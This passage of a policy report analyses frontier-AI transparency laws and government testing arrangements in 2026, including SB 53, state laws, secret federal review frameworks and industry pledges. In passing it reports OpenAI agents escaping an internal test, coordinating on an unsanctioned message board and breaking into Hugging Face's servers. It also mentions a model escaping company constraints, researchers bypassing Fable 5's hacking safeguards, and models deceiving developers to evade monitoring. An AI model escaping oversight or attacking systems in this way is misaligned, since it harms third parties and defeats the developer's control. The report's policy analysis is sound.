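The practical reply to Tillipman and Gantt is that Congress may not act, and until a law passes, a contract may be the only protection available. In July the House passed its defence bill, which included an AI incident reporting programme within the Defense Department, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National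 Security Outlook* (2026).

Gantt answers that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of protection. Whether that is right depends on how much harm the private limit prevents and how long it delays a law. Suppose unregulated AI causes 20 units of harm a year and a fully effective law would arrive in two years. Without a private limit, AI would cause 40 units of harm before the law arrived. A limit that prevents a quarter of the harm reduces it to 15 units a year, so it is worth having if it delays the law by less than eight months. A limit that prevents three-quarters is worth having even if it delays the law by almost six years.

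*Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents an economic model of the same trade-off, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Nobody has measured this delay for AI, so Gantt's claim is not a strong enough reason to reject a private limit that clearly works.

Tillipman herself wants government AI contracts to include testing rights, meaningful disclosure and incident reporting. An agency can demand these from its suppliers before Congress legislates. But the reports would go to the agency, and the public would still need a law to be sure of seeing them.

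## The middle position: laws that bind companies to their own published policies

California's SB 53, and the laws that followed it in New York and Illinois, make a company's own safety framework legally binding. The framework supplies most of what these laws enforce, and the laws keep the company from quietly dropping it.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the computing threshold.

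Outsiders can't easily tell which models qualify. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three did (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5), according to CSIS. Developers often keep their training computation secret, so the real number may be higher. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and must consider whether outsiders could check who falls under them.

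The framework and risk reports concern only catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms thousands of people by giving them bad medical advice in separate conversations falls outside the definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

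### What the public can read

SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company will apply, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus, while another will hold back only a model that makes success ten times as likely. Both comply with SB 53 if they publish these rules and follow them.

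The company must review its framework at least once a year. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so a weaker policy could be in force for almost a month before the public learns of it.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the system card, a document that many developers already publish with new models.

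A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when the company makes the model available to someone else. The public may therefore learn nothing specific about a company's most capable model while it stays in-house.

The company decides what to redact, within the grounds the Act allows, and the Act gives no official a routine right to see the full text.

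SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers more than the reports the Act requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview, though it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Voluntary safety claims therefore carry some legal risk.

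### What only the state can read

A large developer chooses how to assess the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, so it largely determines what its confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services contain.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

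The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or the loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

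SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report an incident from July 2026. One of OpenAI's models escaped the company's constraints and did things that would arguably have been a series of white-collar crimes if a person had done them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). If nobody was hurt and the damage was not catastrophic, the Act would require a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the Act describes.

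From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the Act covers so few developers, the office may struggle to give useful details without revealing which company it is describing.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Protected employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

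Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue, and has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Act doesn't give the rest of the public this remedy.

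The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Even for a large developer, the maximum penalty per violation is modest, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes.

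| Duty | Who owes it | Public or confidential | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public, apart from redactions | Thresholds, safeguards and methods of assessment |
| Revised framework and reasons | Large developers | Public within 30 days, apart from redactions | What to change, and why |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Public, apart from redactions | Very little, since the Act lists the contents |
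| Risk summaries at release | Large developers | Public, apart from redactions | How to assess the risk and how much detail to give |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Large developers | Confidential | How to assess the risk, and the schedule if it is reasonable |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Confidential, with an anonymised public summary each year from 2027 | At first, whether an event meets the definition |
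| Internal whistleblower channel | Large developers | Stays inside the company | The design, if it is reasonable |

### When a federal contract overrides the Act

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. The word "strictly" suggests that this exception covers only cases where the company cannot obey both.

Suppose an intelligence agency commissions a model and forbids the developer from revealing that the model exists. Giving the agency the finished model to use counts as deployment under SB 53, so the developer would normally have to publish a transparency report. Publishing it would break the contract, so that duty doesn't apply to this model, though the developer's duties for its other models remain. If the agency asked only to read the report a week before publication, the developer could meet both obligations,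 and SB 53 would probably still apply.

The exception is broader than national security, which already justifies redactions. It covers a contract with any federal body on any subject, including one signed after the Act took effect. A redacted report normally shows readers that something is missing, but a company that relies on a contract has no duty under the Act to tell California or publish the relevant term. If the company publishes no report, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law or has a contract that excuses it.

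The exception also applies to the whole Act, including its whistleblower rules. If a contract obliged a developer to discipline any employee who told state officials about a project, the developer could argue from the exception's wording that the contract overrides the employee's protection.

For incident reporting, the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's rules if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option may not have to send California anything, but failing to meet the federal standard then violates SB 53. Federal guidance with no legal force of its own can therefore become binding on a company that chooses to follow it.

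### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to be more like SB 53 before the act took effect. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats long passages of SB 53 but gives the state more control. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. It can depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-risk summaries only if the state agrees. If it reports incidents under a federal standard instead, it must send New York copies of the reports.

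A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and the developers will pay for it. No large developer may build, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies its main owners and contacts. The Act exempts academic research and a state-backed computing consortium, but not federal contracts. CSIS notes that legislators removed the bill's original whistleblower protections.

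Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which California and New York considered and dropped. Audits and certain other duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Because the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, it would check whether the company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

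Under the signed law, as described in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the public gets only a "high-level summary" of the audit, while state officials can request the full report. The Senate's version also required the company to publish a redacted copy of the full report, which would show readers how the auditor reached its conclusions. A fact sheet from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists penalty limits for Illinois that match New York's.

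The EU's Code of Practice gives the regulator more information than California's law does, but it gives the public less. The AI Office receives a report on each new high-risk model, while California's officials usually learn no more than the public does about a model on general release. The Code is a voluntary way to meet broadly worded duties in the EU's AI Act. The heaviest of those duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS notes that the Code also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation. Companies that sign it must use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts.

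| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Public | Public | Public | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside check | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used one | As in California | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
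| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Why let companies write the rules?

Defenders of this design usually argue that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. John Bailey makes this case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

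*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an evidence dilemma. Legislating too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that legislators can use later. For instance, if five companies each publish a different threshold for biological risk, regulators can compare how the thresholds work in practice before deciding whether to impose any of them.

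The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Singer and colleagues have ties to it. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives the companies' filings. They still don't present SB 53 as enough, and want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

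Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The company argued that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A developer that publishes a worrying test result may lose customers to one that publishes nothing, and requiring both to publish reduces that disadvantage. But a company can still respond to competition by openly weakening its framework, because SB 53 requires only that it give its reasons.

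Anthropic already had a framework and published system cards, so the law probably required little new work from it. Its endorsement is therefore better evidence that the duties are practical than that they are demanding. OpenAI, which had raised concerns about SB 53, later endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq. The laws have thus influenced at least one company's internal policy. OpenAI may also have wanted the states to agree on one set of rules before any of them passed something stricter.

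A political argument also supports this approach. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A supporter of tougher rules could reasonably accept SB 53 as the version that could pass, without thinking it was the best one.

### Who checks the companies?

The main objection to SB 53 is that the companies set the standard and nobody routinely checks whether they meet it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

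The text of SB 53 mostly supports ARI over Singer and colleagues, who say the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a developer, repeat a test or demand the data behind a summary. The Attorney General could obtain documents in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

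Suppose a company reports that its model gave novices no meaningful help with a biological weapon. That result means little if the testers had only an hour with the model, or used a version that refused most questions about biology. A short public summary could omit either fact without saying anything false, but an evaluator with access to the full results would notice.

CSIS reports that California legislators added mandatory third-party audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, predicted that audits could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

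A second worry is that punishing broken promises encourages companies to promise less. A company that commits to testing its models every three months breaks the law if it misses a test, so it has a reason to commit only to testing "as appropriate," a promise it would almost never break. A company can also separate what it owes by law from what it offers voluntarily, as Anthropic has done by publishing a compliance document apart from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

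The size of this effect depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company promises four tests a year and has a 10% chance of missing each one, so that it misses 0.4 tests a year on average. If the Attorney General discovers one missed test in ten and wins the maximum penalty of $1 million each time, the expected penalty is $40,000 a year. A large developer is unlikely to rewrite its policy or hire another tester to save that much. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably matter more, and both depend on someone noticing the missed test.

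### Private regulators with public licences

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would supervise them instead of writing technical rules for developers. Certification under Ball's proposal is similar, but it would be voluntary for developers.

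Hadfield and Clark's approach addresses the complaint that companies set their own standards, because the government chooses the outcomes and someone has the job of checking. But developers may prefer whichever regulator asks the least of them. For example, a regulator with ten clients each paying 5 a year could earn an extra 10 a year if being lenient attracted two more. If losing its licence would cost it 250 in future income, leniency is profitable whenever the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 4%. The government would therefore have to catch lenient regulators fairly reliably, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to hire privately.

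Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to pay for outside audits. But the auditors have no public safety target to enforce, and they will mostly hold each company to its own rules.

### The bills before Congress

The laws in California, New York and Illinois have so far survived the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the president's December 2025 executive order helped roll back or narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not in those three states. Congress could still override the surviving laws, and the companies want to influence what replaces them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation (ARI 2026).

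In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would turn the three states' approach into federal law. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that it would override certain state laws on AI development for three years. Since the draft builds on the state model, frameworks and release reports would presumably stay public, but under federal rules. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Los Angeles Times called the strongest federal proposal yet.

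A confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Overriding a state's publication duty without an equally strong federal one would leave the public with less disclosure than it has now.

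By 4 December three major proposals were before Congress or in draft, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their differences affect what the government would learn more clearly than what the public would:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so outsiders would still have to judge companies largely by state law and the companies' own frameworks.
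- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The release of a model would itself tell the public that the government had approved it, but the reasons would become public only if someone had to publish them.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see far more than a published summary contains, including evidence about unreleased models, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

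None of the three would override stronger state laws. If one passed in that form, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks and risk summaries under SB 53, regardless of what the new regulator kept confidential.

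## Who can see an obligation: pledges and testing agreements with governments

Anyone can read in SB 53 what a developer must report to the state, even when the report is confidential. Outsiders often cannot read the obligations in the federal government's own testing arrangements. This was less true in the spring of 2026, when the government publicly announced some of these arrangements.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

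The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when the department announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The companies would hand over new models before releasing them so that government scientists could look for security flaws, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Outsiders therefore knew which companies had agreed to testing and roughly what it was for. They could sometimes see results too, because CAISI published assessments of models.

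By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, and Reuters could not establish why. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The deletion hid little, because the press had already reported the companies' names, but it removed an official account that people could have used to check what the companies had agreed to.

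### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and its text is public in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. According to Mondaq, an earlier plan had allowed 90 days of government access.

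Outsiders could learn from the order which agencies were in charge and how long they might have a model, but not the threshold, which the government shares with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order gives officials access to models and calls for nondisclosure terms to protect them, but it does not require anyone to publish what the government finds.

The federal threshold measures cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon. A large developer's summary under SB 53 would still have to address that biological risk. The federal scheme therefore could not replace the state duty on biological risk, even if the government published every result.

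About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. The Hindustan Times article describes a struggle over control of the tests and says some officials were upset that Cairncross was taking over work CAISI already did. OpenAI wanted to preserve CAISI's role.

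The pause continued into November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) found that the centre, by then renamed, was still not publishing its research. Congress had asked for an explanation in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

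The halt in publication hurt outsiders more than the deletion of the web page, because a government assessment can reveal a weakness that a developer would prefer not to mention. Without these assessments, the public relies more heavily on what companies report about themselves.

### A framework for participants only

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers expected to see the details. A White House official responded that just because the details were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

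Officials briefed invited companies the next day. They planned to give the framework's details only to participating companies and not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Other developers could not see the rules that might apply to their next model. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which partners would get early access.

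Secrecy therefore weakens the scheme even as a private channel between developers and the government. SB 53 applies to a new developer as soon as it crosses the threshold, even if no official has heard of it. A voluntary framework that only invited companies can read is likely to miss developers the government does not already know well.

As of September, neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or reveal who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". The public learned that one review had happened, but not which tests the government ran or how the model performed.

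### What the lawsuit uncovered

Protect Democracy requested records from four federal agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information about software vulnerabilities. The White House announced the clearinghouse in July without naming any participating company.

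One of the four agencies, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, produced 132 pages in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them and found nearly everything of interest redacted. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that readers learned little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

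Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, but it had to supply an index describing each one and giving a legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

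| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

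The index showed outsiders that the framework is only seven pages long. It also showed that the government was already telling labs which partners could have early access on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so these decisions did not wait for the finished rules. The draft order was the only record the index identified on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

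Outsiders still could not learn what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. It is also unclear how the government can withhold the framework on national security grounds. The Freedom of Information Act's national security exemption protects only properly classified information, but the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or classified only part of it. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

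### The reasons for secrecy

The government argued in the October letter that releasing the records could cause grave damage to national security. The White House had already argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*.

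This argument is strong for some of the material. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which techniques worry officials most. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The government also drew its list of partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence, and companies might stop sharing those lists if officials published them.

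The argument for secrecy is weaker for the basic rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable but notes that export controls have combined public rules with secret methods for decades. The government has published thresholds for encryption key length and computer hardware performance, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its methods for assessing products classified. De Mooy suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capabilities.

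A model's ability to hack is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key. A computing threshold could also miss a small but capable model such as o1-mini. Still, even a crude public threshold would help a small developer decide whether to contact the government. The government withheld the draft order only to protect internal deliberations and legal advice, so national security also does not explain why the public cannot see the scheme's legal basis.

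The same security review may have limited allied governments' access to new models. In September the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In October Britain's AI minister confirmed that its AI Security Institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, so it may be able to do little if a company delays access at the US government's request.

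Protect Democracy contrasts the government's secrecy with OpenAI's response to a security failure. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, at OpenAI's invitation. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 had joined the attack.

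This is good evidence that a company can voluntarily disclose a serious failure in detail within about six weeks. It is weaker evidence that companies would disclose a failure nobody else knew about, because the attack reached another company's servers and OpenAI could not count on keeping it secret.

### How voluntary is the review?

Formally, developers can refuse. The order creates no penalty for declining to take part, and under its own terms it cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A White House official told CNBC that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

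The main reason to doubt this is the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which came ten days after Trump signed his. The department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against its use for hacking. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Anthropic and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders disputed that the model was uniquely dangerous.

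The government lifted the controls after private negotiations with Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The government did not issue public guidance, so the next developer cannot tell what officials would expect of it.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It was under no order to do so, but said the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news". The government cleared a broad launch in July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that the steps together did, because the government now influences the standards for a model,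 who gets it early and when the public can have it.

Conner (2026) used the same description in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. So did Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who told Semafor that the secret framework could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The lawyers writing in Mondaq were more cautious, saying that participation "may prove closer to de facto mandatory".

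Even a small, unspoken threat of suspension can make refusing more expensive than joining. A company has reason to join if c < Δp × L, where c is the cost of joining, L is the loss from a suspension, and Δp is how much refusing would raise the chance of one. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, half of it from models that the government could suspend. A 19-day suspension, as long as Fable 5's, would cost it about $260 million in revenue. If joining costs $10 million, the company should join even if refusing would raise the chance of a suspension by only four percentage points.

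The evidence for pressure is stronger than the evidence for a licensing system. The government acted against Anthropic before the framework existed, and it did so after reports of a flaw in a model, not after a refusal to join. Anthropic's existing testing agreement with the Commerce Department did not protect it. But a senior official told Politico anonymously that the controls were a final step after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, which suggests that a lack of cooperation did matter.

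The best way to test whether a review is compulsory in practice would be to see what happens to a developer that declines one. Outsiders cannot do this while the list of participants is secret. Even if the review is compulsory in practice, the public still does not get a report.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is much easier to see. Trump posted the text on social media. The companies promised four layers of checks:

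- Internal controls would monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team would make sure the controls worked and fix any problems.
- Independent outside auditors would assess whether the systems worked as their designers intended.
- An independent committee would oversee the teams running the controls.

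Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the controls and the internal team. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes the auditors' task, and the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes the committee.

The accord's controls cover biological and chemical threats, which the June order's test does not. They also apply during training, so they could catch a danger in a model before the company has decided to release it.

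The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The White House then published the dates, which Stan lists.

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
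| Announce a dated roadmap for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent committee, which will check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Because of these deadlines, a journalist or other outsider could ask each company on 1 January whether it had hired an auditor and, if so, which one. But a company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The committee's meeting is also an aim rather than a requirement.

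None of the five items is a promise to publish an audit's findings. Only the roadmap calls for an announcement, and it describes what a company plans to do. The companies could meet every deadline without telling the public whether an auditor had found a serious problem. By contrast, from 2028 Illinois will require at least a high-level public summary of each audit. The 2023 White House pledge also included public reports on safety evaluations, although companies have kept that pledge unevenly.

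Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that officials would not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". This arrangement would add a second check on the companies' claims, but the public would have to trust both the board and the officials.

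Who sees an audit's findings affects what the audit can achieve. Suppose an auditor finds that a company has skipped a test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons. If only the board sees this finding, it can order the company to run the test, and might act faster without the embarrassment of publicity. But the board might also decide that a delay would cost too much, and customers, legislators and rival companies would not know about that decision.

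### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

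The promise to share alerts goes further than the dated commitments in the White House accord, which include no duty to warn anyone else about an incident. An alert after the Hugging Face attack, for example, could have helped other developers check their own test environments. But signatories can share an alert among themselves without telling the public.

The Paris Call's testing promise is weaker than the accord's. All six companies in the accord agreed to hire an auditor by a fixed date, while a signatory to the Paris Call can decide that outside testing is not appropriate. The Call also has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

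OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call, which the United States and China did not sign. An outsider therefore has to compare several documents to find out what a particular company has promised, and the company may also have made private commitments that appear in none of them.

### The published terms of OpenAI's restructuring

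A government can negotiate detailed safety terms with a company and still publish them. OpenAI began as a charity, which gave power over its 2025 restructuring to two state attorneys general, Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public mission as well as profit. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan in return for a set of conditions.

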